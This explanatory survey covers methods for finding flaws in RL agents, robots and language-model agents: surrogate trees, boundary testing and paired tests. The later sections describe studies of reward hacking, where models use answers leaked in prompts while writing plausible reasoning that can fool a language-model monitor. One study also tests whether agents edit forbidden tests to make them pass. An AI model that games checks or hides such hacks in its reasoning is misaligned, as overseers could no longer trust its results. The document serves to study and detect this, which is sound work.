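These results don't show that using all visited states is better than using boundary points, because Qian and colleagues compared the two methods directly only on CartPole, a simple two-action balancing task, where they performed about equally. A high score is again a poor guide to how closely a rule matches the agent's actions. The logistic rule for the DQN lander earned nearly twice the agent's return but matched the agent's action in only 73.0% of states, while the tree matched 78.0% and earned less than half.

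The table omits the A2C agents in the two Atari games because they took the same action in every recorded state, which Qian and colleagues consider uninformative. For finding flaws, however, this is the most informative result in the study. The tree for the Ms. Pac-Man agent is a single leaf that covers 173,506 states and always chooses action 8, regardless of what is on the screen.

LunarLander also shows how much easier a tree is to read when its features have names. The PPO tree first tests vertical velocity, then the rate of rotation, then vertical velocity again, and one path fires the main engine when the craft is falling. An engineer can judge whether this makes sense. But Qian and colleagues published only the first three levels of each tree, and the returns they report are for the full trees, not the shortened ones that people can read.

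Both studies asked people to trace states through a tree and name the resulting action, so neither tested whether they could find a flaw. The questions in the second study also seem to come from the earlier tree, since they give values for features 2, 4 and 12, while the new tree's worked example tests features 13, 7 and 11.

### Using an agent's own rules to test it

A surrogate does not have to cover every state. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) extract separate rules from an agent, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north". They keep a rule only if it is at least 90% accurate and applies in at least 1% of cases.

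They then use their knowledge of the game to generalise each rule. Pac-Man works the same way in every direction, so a rule about north should also hold for east, south and west. The program forces the agent to obey all four versions and measures its reward. If the reward rises significantly, the agent had probably learned the rule in one direction but not applied it properly in the others. In one level, for instance, agents improved when the program stopped them from moving towards a wall with no food in that direction.

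Across six Pac-Man levels, between 8% and 16% of the generalised rule sets revealed a weakness, compared with at most 4% of random rules. *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning* (Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci, 2026), a talk about the work, puts the Pac-Man figure at about 15%, but the average across the six levels is 12%. In five driving tasks, the method's rates were 5% to 16%, and random rules did better in three of them. The test for a significant rise used a threshold of 5%, so the lowest of these rates could be due to chance.

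Rules can also help explain a known flaw. The researchers saw that their PPO agents often ran into dangerous ghosts while chasing them for points. Ghosts are safe to touch only while they are "scared". In the smallest level, ghost features appeared about as often in the PPO agents' rules as in the DQN agents' rules (78% and 82%), but features about whether a ghost was scared appeared much less often in the PPO agents' rules (21%, compared with 60% for DQN). The PPO agents seem to have partly overlooked whether a ghost was safe to touch.

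This evidence is only suggestive, because a feature can influence an agent without appearing in its rules. On the largest level, even the DQN agents' rules rarely mentioned whether a ghost was scared (13%, compared with 5% for PPO). One could test this directly by changing a nearby ghost from scared to dangerous, without moving it, and checking whether the agent still chases it.

### Training the tree itself

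An agent trained as a small decision tree from the start would need no surrogate, so fidelity would not be an issue. In *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) examined why training a tree this way is difficult. They point out that the best tree for a task may be quite different from the tree that best imitates a neural network, which is a good reason to train trees directly.

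In one method, the learner can either ask a question about the state, such as "is x at most 1?", or take an action in the environment. It must choose based only on the answers it has received since its last action. If it could see the full state, it would have no reason to ask questions, and its choices would not form a decision tree. But hiding the state makes learning much harder, because the same answers can apply to several states that require different actions.

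Kohler and colleagues tried this in a grid of four cells with the goal at the bottom right. The best small tree has one test, going right if x is at most 1 and down otherwise. Across many training settings, the standard Q-learning algorithm found this tree only 3% of the time, although it found an ordinary optimal policy for the same grid 50% of the time. It usually produced a tree with no tests that always took the same action. Training worked reliably on a task in which hiding the state did no harm.

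They recommend focusing on imitation, or on trees whose shape is fixed in advance. Inspectors will therefore usually have to work with surrogates fitted to an existing network, and need to know how these can mislead them.

### High agreement can hide a flaw

Suppose an agent turns towards the goal at every junction except the 2% that have a flashing lamp on the other side, where it turns towards the lamp. A decision tree that tests only which side the goal is on matches 98% of the agent's choices, but it misses the flaw and makes the agent look sound. Describing the flaw takes more tests, which improve agreement by at most 2 percentage points, so they are among the first removed when someone prunes the tree to make it readable.

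Bastani and colleagues give an extreme example of how poorly agreement with a policy can predict reward. In a long corridor, the best policy walks left and then steps down a shaft to a prize. A surrogate that always walks left differs from this policy at only one state on the policy's path, the one above the shaft, yet it earns nothing. One that always walks right disagrees at almost every step but reaches a second prize worth nearly as much.

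VIPER's weighting is designed to address this problem by giving the state above the shaft a large weight. But the weights come from the network's own estimates of return. If the network has never lost reward by following the lamp, its estimates may barely differ between actions in states where the lamp is wrong, so VIPER may give little weight to the states that would reveal the flaw.

A better safeguard is to examine the states where the tree and the agent disagree. In ReShap's tree for the Ms. Pac-Man PPO agent, one leaf assigns action 7 to 76,141 recorded states. The agent chose another action in 242 of them, or about 0.3%, which is few enough for an inspector to look through. If these states are scattered along the edges of the leaf, the tree's border is probably just slightly off. If they share a feature, such as a flashing lamp, the tree has left out a rule.

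A tree can match the agent's actions perfectly and still split on the wrong one of two correlated features. In the grass-and-sand maze, suppose the inspector had recorded only ordinary training runs, where sand always comes with a pill on the left. Splitting by floor and splitting by pill would then both give an impurity of 0, so CART would choose between them arbitrarily. It might produce the tree "if the pill is on the left, go left", which would have 100% fidelity even though the agent ignores the pill.

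The Pong tree may not reveal a flaw in the network it imitates. Bastani and colleagues' network played from images, but the inputs they list for the tree describe only the ball and the player's own paddle. If the network relied on the opponent's paddle, as the Pong agents that Delfosse and colleagues tested did, the tree could still have imitated it well by using the ball. Hiding the opponent would then make the network play badly without affecting the tree.

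For the PPO agent on CartPole, SILVER's linear rule gives equal weight to the pole's angle and its speed of rotation, while ReShap's gives the angle about 6.5 times as much weight as the speed. Both rules balance the pole about equally well, so we can't tell from their scores which one describes the agent.

VIPER's data are a little better in this respect, because its early trees make mistakes. In the T-maze with the coloured signal, an early tree might steer the agent across the corridor, and the network would then have to choose an action where the signal and the agent's location disagree. But if the maze always pairs sand with a pill on the left, such mistakes won't separate the two.

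An inspector can instead set the features by hand, record the agent's action, and fit the tree to the results, as in the 200 runs at the start. They can also test a finished tree one split at a time, by moving only that split's feature across its threshold and checking whether the agent's action changes. Both methods are easy when the feature is a floor or a pill, but much harder for feature 12 of the Ms. Pac-Man tree, because nobody knows how to alter the screen so that only that feature changes.

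## Automated search for the states where decisions or outcomes change

When an inspector can't vary a feature by hand, or doesn't know which one to vary, a program can search for revealing states. Some programs search for states where the agent's choice changes or matters most, and others for states where its success turns into failure. The two kinds of states often differ.

### Decision boundaries and failure boundaries

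Suppose an agent is driving a car towards a wall and always starts braking 30 metres away, whatever the speed. Its decision boundary is therefore at a distance of 30 metres. The brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, so a car travelling at v metres per second needs v²/16 metres to stop. If the car starts more than 30 metres from the wall, it stops in time only if v²/16 is at most 30, which means a speed of up to about 21.9 metres per second.

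The *failure boundary* separates situations in which the agent succeeds from those in which it fails. For starts beyond 30 metres, it is at 21.9 metres per second. Cars travelling at 21 and 23 metres per second brake at the same place, but only the faster one hits the wall.

The decision boundary depends only on what the agent chooses in each state, while the failure boundary also depends on the agent's later choices, the physics, chance and the tester's definition of failure. The outcome can therefore change from success to failure between states where the agent chooses the same action, and many of the places where its action changes can have no effect on the outcome.

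Some failures are also unavoidable. At 25 metres per second the car needs 39 metres to stop, so no agent could prevent a crash if the car started 35 metres from the wall. This agent also crashes from 50 metres, where braking immediately would have avoided the wall, so only that crash is evidence of a flaw. The agent doesn't account for speed when choosing where to brake, but a search that only listed crashes would not identify this cause.

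### Generating states to order

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, generate pictures of states in which an agent would favour a particular action, or would expect a very good or very bad result. Their method has three steps:

1. The agent plays, with occasional random moves, while a program records 10,000 frames.
2. A network learns to compress each frame into a point in a 100-dimensional space and to redraw the frame from that point. Training penalises differences between the original and redrawn pixels, especially in parts of the picture that affect the agent. It also penalises differences in how the agent responds to the two frames. A third penalty keeps the points close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that new points drawn from it also produce plausible frames.
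3. The program starts from a random point and moves it step by step until the redrawn frame meets a chosen target.

The targets use the agent's estimates q₁, …, q_m of the return from each of its m actions. One is based on a soft maximum,

M(q) = Σ qᵢ e^(βqᵢ) / Σ e^(βqᵢ),

which approaches the largest estimate as β grows. A search for low M finds states where even the best action has poor prospects. Another target looks for a large gap between the best and worst actions. None of the published targets looks for a decision boundary, where the top two estimates are equal, but users can define their own and could minimise the gap between those two.

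The team generated pictures for 50 Atari games, but the weaknesses they describe come from one of these games and a driving simulator. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that must surface for oxygen. When the team generated states in which the agent valued a given action highly, many pictures showed an almost empty oxygen meter. This happened for every action, although only going up makes sense when oxygen is low. They then watched the agent play and found that it died mostly from suffocation.

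The agent seems to ignore its oxygen meter, although an agent that responds to the meter but surfaces too late would also suffocate. To check, an inspector could refill the meter, leave the rest of the game unchanged and see whether the agent's choice changes.

In the simulator, the team trained an agent to drive fast while avoiding pedestrians. The pictures generated for the brake action mostly contained cars and people, but one showed an empty road, where the agent had no need to brake. The cause was unclear from the picture. The agent could have been following a misleading cue or reacting to a meaningless detail.

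Another agent was trained only with pedestrians who crossed at traffic lights or when no car was coming. Pictures of states where it expected a low return showed cars, traffic lights and junctions, but no person about to be hit. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that the agent did not recognise the danger to pedestrians. In a test with people who crossed while looking at their phones, the agent ran them over.

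The lack of imminent collisions with people in the generated pictures would have been weak evidence on its own. The paper shows 16 pictures, and if a tenth of the agent's worst states had involved such a collision, 16 independent samples would still have missed them all 19% of the time. The generator had also presumably seen few such collisions, so it may have been unable to draw one. The drive among distracted pedestrians established the blind spot.

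Some generated pictures also lose information that the agent needs. The agent averaged 14 in Pong with both real and redrawn frames, but its average in Q\*bert fell from 64 with real frames to 31 with redrawn ones. An inspector should therefore recreate the situation shown in any suspicious picture in the real game before concluding that the agent is flawed.

### Testing close to a point of no return

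Programs tend to fail near the values where a rule starts or stops applying, so software testers try those values first, a practice called *boundary-value testing*. If a discount starts at age 65, for example, they test ages 64, 65 and 66. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Córdoba and colleagues, 2022) adapted this practice to agents that play Super Mario Bros.

They call a state bad if every possible policy is certain to fail from it. A *boundary state* is a state that is not bad but has at least one action that can lead to a bad state. The car travelling at 25 metres per second is in a boundary state just over 39 metres from the wall, where it can still avoid a crash by braking but will crash if it waits. Boundary states depend only on the environment, so they are the same for all agents with the same actions, even if the agents' decision and failure boundaries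 differ.

To find the boundary states, a program plays the level by trying one action after another. Whenever Mario dies, the program backtracks and tries a different action, until it completes the level. The successful sequence of moves is the reference run, and the boundary states are the points on it where the program had to backtrack.

If the game is partly random, the program repeats each action enough times that rarer outcomes are likely to appear. Repeating an action 22 times gives a 90% chance that an outcome with a 10% probability appears at least once.

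The team then replays the reference run up to a chosen point and lets the agent take over for 40 steps. The agent fails the test if it loses a life. The team chooses the handover points in three ways:

- The simple tests hand over at each boundary state.
- The interval tests also hand over a few steps earlier or later on the reference run.
- The action-coverage tests go back k steps from a boundary state and force every possible sequence of k moves before handing over.

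The reference run shows that Mario can survive from the points on it, so failures in the simple and interval tests are usually avoidable. Failures in the action-coverage tests are less certain to be avoidable, because the forced moves may leave Mario with no way to survive.

After 80,000 training games, an agent that could only run and jump to the right failed 10% of the simple tests. The agent with the most available actions failed about 38%. It failed least often at the early boundary states, which it had practised most, so lack of practice is a likely explanation for its failures. Across agents, stages of training and types of test, higher reward generally went with a lower failure rate (correlation −0.7).

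The tests would probably miss a shortcut based on scenery, because training and testing used the same level, where each pit always has the same surroundings. For instance, an agent that jumped when it saw a particular bush would clear the pit behind it every time. Detecting this would require moving the pit while leaving the bush in place.

Tappler and colleagues also created more varied starting points by *fuzzing*, or automatically generating many altered inputs. Their program inserts, removes and changes moves in the reference run, then favours versions that reach new states and still earn reward. They replay the start of such a run, let the agent take over, and compare its average reward with what the rest of the run would have earned. For handovers early in the level, only the fully trained agent with two moves did better than the altered runs. This comparison gives a standard for competence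 when the best possible score is unknown. The initial search took minutes and the fuzzing a few hours on an ordinary laptop, while training the agents took days on a computing cluster.

### Two nearly identical drives

In *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) search directly for the failure boundary. They tested Dave-2, a neural network that steers a simulated car from camera images and learned by imitating an autopilot rather than by reinforcement learning. Dave-2 outputs a continuous steering angle, so it has no separate decision regions to map, but there is still a boundary between staying in the lane and leaving it.

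A test state consists of the car's position, direction and speed on a fixed track. A *boundary state pair* is two such states, at most 0.4 metres, 7.2 degrees and 3 km/h apart, where the car stays in its lane for 12.5 seconds when started from one state but not from the other. In one pair, the car entered a bend at the same place and angle both times, but stayed on the road at about 24 km/h and ran off it at about 27 km/h.

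The program GenBo starts from a pair of easy states. It makes them harder in small steps by moving the car away from the centre of the lane, turning it away from the direction of the road or increasing its speed. It then uses bisection to find the step where one drive succeeds and the other fails.

These pairs are unstable because small timing differences in the simulator can lead to different outcomes from the same start. The researchers therefore repeated each pair three times and kept it if, in at least two repetitions, one drive succeeded and the other failed. They then ran the remaining pairs ten more times and kept those where this happened at least once.

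This procedure does not prove that the small difference between the two starts affects the outcome. If the car succeeded half the time from both, one drive would succeed and the other fail in half of all repetitions, and the pair would pass the check of three repetitions half the time. Such a pair is near the failure boundary, but to attribute the failures to the extra 3 km/h, an inspector would have to run each start many times and compare the success rates.

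GenBo made 40 attempts per search and found an average of 10.7 pairs for the least trained version of the network, 5.9 for the most trained, and 1.3 for the autopilot, which has access to the exact shape of the track. The autopilot recovered from 89% of the starts where the most trained network failed, so the network could have avoided most of those failures. The remaining 11% may have been too difficult for any driver.

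The researchers let the autopilot drive from the failing starts and used its steering to retrain the two best versions of the network. On eight new tracks, the average success rate rose from 8.8% to 32.8% for one version and from 18.8% to 32.5% for the other. This is evidence that the network had lacked practice in recovering from difficult positions. However, both versions still failed about two thirds of their drives on these tracks, and the search had not identified any cue the network might be following.

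### Testing where the choice matters

Many of an agent's choices have little effect on the outcome. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) therefore ranks states by how much the agent's choice of action affects safety. Let e(s, a) be the highest achievable probability of staying safe after the agent takes action a in state s. The rank of s is the difference between the largest and smallest e(s, a) over all actions.

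For example, suppose an agent is next to a slippery tile beside lava. It can stay safe by turning away, but if it steps onto the tile, even the best play afterwards ends in the lava 40% of the time, so the rank is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. In the middle of a safe room, every action has e = 1, so the rank is 0 and there is no need to test the agent there.

The program checks which action the agent takes in each of the highest-ranked states and removes the alternatives from its model of the environment. It then calculates two probabilities of staying safe from each state. The optimistic one is for an agent that makes the safest choice in every unchecked state, and the pessimistic one is for an agent that makes the most dangerous choice. A state is safe if even the pessimistic probability is high enough, and unsafe if even the optimistic one is too low. The program then updates the ranks and repeats the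 process, so when it finds a dangerous choice, it next examines the states that lead there.

In a grid with 196 states, the program needed 33 questions to classify every state for one agent, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. When it chose its questions at random, it had to ask about almost every state. This agent had always started from the same place in training. Another agent, trained from random starting places, was safe wherever safety was possible, so the first agent's avoidable failures probably came from lack of practice.

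The result is a complete map of the failure boundary, but only within the model. The model must include every relevant state and the probability of each transition, and the agent must always choose the same action in the same state. The team produced such a map for a drone model with 25,517 states. In the two noisiest conditions, policies designed specifically to be safe were unsafe in 15 and 775 states where a safe choice existed.

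For the game Skiing, which has about 2.2 million states, the program groups similar states and tests 20% of each group. If any test fails, it marks the whole group as unsafe. This needs up to five times fewer tests, but it no longer guarantees finding every unsafe state. If a group of 25 states contains a single unsafe one, testing five of them misses it 80% of the time.

The map also depends on what counts as failure. In Skiing, the team tested only whether the agent avoided trees and poles. Delfosse and colleagues saw a skier stop between the flags and stay there, and that agent would have passed this test. A different specification could detect this behavior, but someone would have to think of testing for it.

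The method does not distinguish incompetence from shortcuts either. An inspector could look for a feature shared by the unsafe states and absent from similar safe ones, then vary that feature and check whether the agent's choice changes.

### Directions in which a policy is unstable

Korkmaz examines the agent's sensitivity to small changes in pixels. In each state, the method calculates the direction g in which changing the pixels lowers the probability of the agent's preferred action fastest. It then combines the directions from many states in the matrix

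L = average of g gᵀ.

The eigenvector of L with the largest eigenvalue is the single direction that best matches the sensitivities across all these states. It has one value per pixel, so a program can display it as an image.

This calculation gives more weight to states near a decision boundary. With two actions, the length of g is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the preferred action. This factor is 0.5 at the boundary and 0.01 when p is 0.99. L uses the square of the length, so if the network is otherwise equally sensitive in both states, the boundary state counts 2,500 times as much.

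Korkmaz applied the method to agents in Freeway, BankHeist, RoadRunner and Pong, and compared the directions from two sets of states using a score between 0 and 1. The score measures how much of the strongest sensitivity in one set the direction from the other set captures. Between separate runs of the same agent in the unmodified game, it ranged from 0.99 in Freeway to 0.49 in Pong. Blurring the frames lowered it to 0.27 in Freeway and 0.08 in Pong. Because the direction can vary between ordinary runs, an inspector needs to compare those runs before attributing a shift in direction to a change in the picture.

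The study also examined agents given robust training, which penalises a network if small input changes could make another action look better. These agents still had unstable directions, but in different parts of the image and concentrated in smaller areas. In RoadRunner and Freeway, their sensitivity also varied more from one state to the next. Korkmaz describes these swings as dramatically larger, but does not report the same result for Pong, where the study also measured sensitivity over time. The swings show that robust training can leave an agent very sensitive in particular states, but not that the agent fails more often overall.

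The method finds brittleness. In Pong, for example, the image highlighted the area where the agent's own paddle moves. Like a saliency map, the image doesn't show what the agent would do if an object moved, so an inspector testing for a shortcut would still have to move whole objects, such as the opponent's paddle.

### From a failure to its cause

Newer search programs are designed to find failures sooner and to find more varied ones. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) introduces PRT, which spreads its tests evenly but by default starts at the edges of the allowed range of test settings. These edges are a third kind of boundary, set by the tester before the agent makes any choice. Testers who expect failures elsewhere, based on experience, can direct the search there. On three test tasks, PRT was consistently among the fastest of five methods at finding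 a first failure, and its tests were the most varied.

Finding varied failures matters because a thousand crashes at the same bend may have a single cause. Variety has become a research topic of its own, and *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) cites work on both varied tests and varied faults. But even a varied list of failures doesn't identify their causes. In *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026) present automated diagnosis as a new research direction, but they address actions that go wrong during use, such as a command that produces the wrong movement, rather than flaws learned in training.

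For now, a person has to do most of the diagnosis. They can first check whether a competent driver would have succeeded from the same start, as the autopilot usually did. If so, they can test for brittleness by making small changes to the camera image that shouldn't affect driving. They should do this well inside the region where the car normally succeeds, because near a failure boundary a tiny change can alter the outcome for any driver, even a competent one.

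Detecting a shortcut still requires a cue conflict. Biagiola and Tonella's evaluation includes one, a mirror image of the training track. The most trained network never failed on the original track but failed every run on the mirrored one, before and after retraining on GenBo's pairs. It may have learned to rely on the direction in which the original track mostly bends, or on scenery to one side, but the researchers did not investigate this. A simple check would be to show the network camera images and their mirror images. If it steers by the shape of the road, its steering angles for an image and its mirror image should be equal and opposite.

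## Tests on language-model and robot agents

Researchers can run the mirror-image check without mapping the driving network's decisions. They test language models and robots in a similar way, using pairs of inputs that differ in one respect.

### Why the boundary can't be drawn

The junction with a goal and a lamp has only two inputs, so you can draw the agent's decision boundary on paper. A language model's input is text, which can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. The smallest edit adds, removes or replaces one token, which is a word or part of a word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token question has about a million versions with one token replaced (20 × 49,999), and most of them are gibberish. The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of distance, because adding "not" can reverse a request, while a complete paraphrase can keep its meaning.

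*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* therefore defines the local decision boundary around an input x as a set of labelled inputs rather than a surface. The set contains all inputs within some distance ε of x, each with its correct label. The experts who write the edited examples decide which inputs count as close, just as someone has to decide which cells in a maze count as neighbours.

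Video makes decision boundaries hard to inspect because it has so many inputs. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) tested robots that receive three colour images of 224 × 224 pixels at a time, or 451,584 numbers. Most routes from one image to another pass through pictures that no camera could take, such as one of a half-faded mug. The robots' movements are also continuous, like Dave-2's steering, so there are no separate regions to map.

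A paired test compares an agent's behaviour on an input with its behaviour on the same input after one change, and averages the difference over many inputs. This is an intervention, like moving the pill in the grass-and-sand maze. The test doesn't locate a decision boundary, but the average can show that the change moves inputs across one. If an agent always acts the same way on the same question, and a tag raises its rate of web searches by 39 percentage points, then the tag moves at least 39% of the questions across a decision boundary.

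### A tag that triggers a search

Many language-model agents can call tools, such as a web search or a program that runs Python code. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can learn to call a tool because of a meaningless tag. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 mathematical problems, where Python helps. The agent earned a reward for a correct final answer, and unnecessary searches did not reduce that reward.

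In each training run, the researchers attached one tag to every question of one kind. Three tags suggested searching: a fake web-index label, the word "reference" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. Three others suggested programming, such as the opening line of a Python script. None of the six carried information about whether the question required a tool.

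The measure is

Δ = (rate of tool calls with the tag) − (rate of tool calls without it),

calculated on the same questions. A positive Δ counts as a shortcut only if the tool gives no advantage on those questions, which is why the researchers counted web searches on mathematical problems. The table shows the results for agents that had seen a search tag on every factual question in training. GSM8K is a collection of school-level word problems that the agents had not trained on, and DeepMath is the harder source of the training problems.

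| Search tag | DeepMath, with tag | DeepMath, without | Δ | GSM8K, with tag | GSM8K, without | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | +19.9 | 40.1% | 0.9% | +39.2 |
| "Reference" | 9.5% | 1.8% | +7.7 | 21.3% | 1.2% | +20.1 |
| Answer format | 23.4% | 1.7% | +21.7 | 9.5% | 0.0% | +9.5 |

Agents trained on the same questions without tags had a Δ of at most 1.8, so nearly all of the effect comes from the pairing in training. In the most extreme case, accuracy would not have revealed the effect, because the agent with the web-index label got 84.4% of the GSM8K problems right without the tag and 83.0% with it, despite all the extra searches.

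The programming tags, which the researchers attached to the mathematical problems, had little effect. On factual questions, they changed the rate of Python calls by between −0.3 and +5.2 points. A learned shortcut explains little of the 5.2-point increase, because the same tag raised the rate by 3.4 points in the untrained model and by 4.1 points in an agent trained without tags.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well. During training, accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on the mathematical problems stayed between 45% and 50%. But the programming tags might also have been weaker cues. To separate these explanations, the researchers swapped the tags, attaching the programming tags to factual questions and the search tags to mathematical problems. The table gives the largest Δ for each combination,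 counting searches in the first column and Python calls in the second:

| | Tag on factual questions (well learned) | Tag on mathematical problems (poorly learned) |
|---|---|---|
| Tag suggests the right tool for the question | +39.2 | +5.2 |
| Tag suggests the other tool | +3.5 | +2.2 |

A large effect appeared only when the agent had learned the task and the tag suggested the right tool. This is good evidence that the tag's meaning matters, since the upper and lower left cells differ only in the tags. The evidence about competence is weaker, because the two columns also differ in the tool and the kind of question. The published accuracy curves don't show how often the agent called Python on the mathematical problems. If it rarely did, the tags would seldom have accompanied a Python call, and the agent would have had little opportunity to learn to associate the two. Training the agent until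 it used Python well, then repeating the test, would settle whether competence matters.

The researchers also varied how reliably the answer-format tag indicated a factual question. When 80% of the tagged questions were factual, Δ was still 11.7 on DeepMath and 8.4 on GSM8K, but at 70% it was zero on both. Each figure comes from one training run of one small model, so the threshold may differ for other agents. The model learned the shortcut here even when the tag was wrong one time in five, whereas in CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels removed much of the problem.

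Finally, Yang and colleagues changed the reward so that the agent lost 0.5 for every tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary. Δ fell to between 0.0 and +0.3 for all three search tags, with no loss of accuracy. However, the reported results for this reward cover only mathematical problems, where the right number of searches is about zero, so an agent that had stopped searching would look just as good. Testing the agent on factual questions too would show whether it still searches when it should.

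### Passing a test by ignoring the input

Liu and colleagues' robot experiments show that a one-sided test can be misleading. Each robot runs a *vision-language-action policy*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers further trained an existing policy, π0.5, on 500 demonstrations in which a person steered the robot to put a named object in a named container. In a successful demonstration, the target fills the view of the robot's wrist camera as the hand approaches. The policy can therefore learn to reach for whatever is prominent in that view, without using the instruction.

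To test this, the researchers placed another object near the wrist camera, away from the path to the target. The ordinary robot picked this distractor in 68% of 50 trials, compared with 12% for a robot without a wrist camera. But the robot without the camera also completed fewer of its ordinary tasks, 26% compared with 42%. It avoided the distractor partly because it couldn't see well enough to pick up many objects.

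The researchers therefore added trials in which the robot should change its action because the instruction named the object that had served as the distractor. They also compared what the robot did after a secure grasp, when it should lift, with what it did after its hand had closed on nothing, when it should not lift. PerturBot is their improved training method.

| Policy | Takes the object when told to take another | Takes it when told to take it | Lifts after an empty grasp | Lifts after a secure grasp |
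|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68% | 88% | 82% | 94% |
| No wrist camera | 12% | 48% | 88% | 90% |
| PerturBot | 20% | 90% | 24% | 92% |

Subtracting the first column from the second shows that the instruction changes the choice by 20 percentage points for the ordinary robot, 36 for the one without a wrist camera and 70 for PerturBot. By this measure, the robot without the camera follows instructions better than the ordinary one, although it is worse at the task. The same subtraction for lifting gives 12, 2 and 68 points, so the first two robots lift almost regardless of whether they are holding anything.

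Liu and colleagues turned the two-sided test into a score that needs no robot. They edit a recorded input and compare the policy's planned movements before and after. For edits that should make no difference, such as adding an object off the path, R is the average size of the change in movement, relative to the size of the correct movement. For edits that should make a difference, such as naming another object, they know the required change Δa\* from two recordings of an expert starting from the same state. If the policy changes its movement by δ, then

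S = average of (δ · Δa\*) / ‖Δa\*‖²,

which is 1 if the policy makes exactly the required change and 0 if it makes none. After limiting both numbers to the range from 0 to 1, the researchers combine them as

score = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R).

A policy that ignores the edited input has R = 0 but also S = 0, so it scores 0. A policy with R = 0.3 and S = 0.8 scores about 0.75.

Across 36 trained policies, this score correlated at 0.72 with avoiding failures in the shortcut trials, compared with 0.44 for stability alone (1 − R) and 0.31 for ordinary task success. Stability alone also ranked the robot without a wrist camera above the ordinary one. All 36 policies came from 12 training recipes for the same robot and task, so the score may predict failures less well elsewhere.

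PerturBot changes the training data by adding distractors to the wrist-camera images, describing each action in more detail, and including random movements and failed attempts labeled with what the robot actually did. These changes doubled task success to 84%. Increasing the number of ordinary demonstrations from 125 to 1,000 helped much less. Success for a robot trained without these changes rose from 30% to 48%, but it still picked the distractor in 66% of trials, down from 74%. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed that the shortcut had barely changed.

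In a simulator, the researchers tested a similar shortcut in language. They chose pairs of tasks that use the same object, such as pressing a stapler and moving it, and gave the instruction for one in the starting scene of the other. The ordinary policy performed the scene's usual task in 52 of 100 trials and the instructed task in 36. With PerturBot, the counts were 19 and 71. Both tasks in a pair were possible in either scene, so impossible instructions can't explain the failures. However, the scene favoured the usual task, as did the object's name.

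### Swapping the hint

A language model that writes out its reasoning can use a leaked answer and still produce a plausible derivation. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) created this situation in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* by putting the correct answer to each math problem in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. They set up a similar leak for programming problems.

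Their paired test replaces the correct hint with an incorrect one. If the model answers correctly both times, they label its response honest. If it is right only with the correct hint, they label the response a hack. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the leak got 67.9% of math test problems right when the prompt contained the correct hint, but only 5.7% passed the paired test. The same model trained without leaks reached 48.4%.

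The test can label an honest answer as a hack. Suppose a model ignores the hint and solves a problem on 70% of its attempts. After answering correctly with the correct hint, it will still fail with the incorrect one 30% of the time, and the test will label its correct answer as a hack. In mathematics, a stricter rule could apply that label only if the model gives the planted wrong answer when shown the incorrect hint, as a model that follows hints should.

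Wang and colleagues used these labels to compare three detectors that judge a response without running the paired test. In the first, another language model reads the reasoning and looks for signs of a hack. The second, TRACE, cuts the reasoning short at various points and makes the model answer at once, since a model that took its answer from the hint needs little reasoning to reach it. The third, their own, calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make the reasoning more likely, and compresses this change into a "gradient fingerprint" of 1,024 numbers. K-means sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. A strong language model then reads 16 typical responses from each cluster to decide which one contains the hacks.

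The researchers scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that the detector flags. On the programming problems, the fingerprints scored about 80%, TRACE about 60% and the language-model reader about 10%. These scores are hard to interpret alone because F1 depends on how common hacks are. At one late stage of the programming run, 81% of responses were hacks. If F1 treats hacks as the class to find, a detector that flagged every response at that stage would have scored 2 × 0.81 / 1.81, or about 90%. The detectors' ranking on the same responses is therefore more informative than the 80% figure.

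The paired test also showed that written reasoning can easily mislead a reader. Midway through the programming run, the strong language model judged all the typical responses in the better cluster to be honest, but by the paired test only about 55% of the cluster was honest. The typical responses may have been honest more often than the rest, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the language model tended to overestimate honesty. This affects their third task, multiple-choice logic questions, where a model can guess the right answer and there is no hint to swap. The labels for this task come from a language model that read the reasoning, so the detectors' scores measure agreement with that model.

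The fingerprints also helped repair the model. The researchers stopped training before hacks became dominant, kept the correct responses that the fingerprints marked as honest, and trained the model further on those. Its true accuracy in mathematics reached 37.1%, compared with 32.0% when they chose correct responses at random. In programming, the figures were 23.3% and 15.9%.

### A repair that cannot pass the tests

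The leaked answers gave a model an easier way to reach a goal it could also reach honestly. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) studied what agents do when they cannot reach the stated goal honestly. Each of seven software projects contained a real bug that the agent could fix and a test that no correct fix could pass. The instructions forbade changing the tests. An agent could fix the bug and report the contradiction, stop, or edit the failing test to make it pass.

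Zhang kept the tasks the same and changed what the agents knew. All the agents learned that the test was contradictory and that editing it was forbidden. Some also read that another agent had edited it without being punished, or that someone had blocked such an edit as a violation. Others received a false claim that they had permission. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Adding up the valid runs over all models, wordings and sets of tools gives:

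| Additional information | Runs | Runs with a forbidden edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0 |
| Another agent's edit went unpunished | 53 | 0 |
| Another agent's edit was blocked | 51 | 0 |
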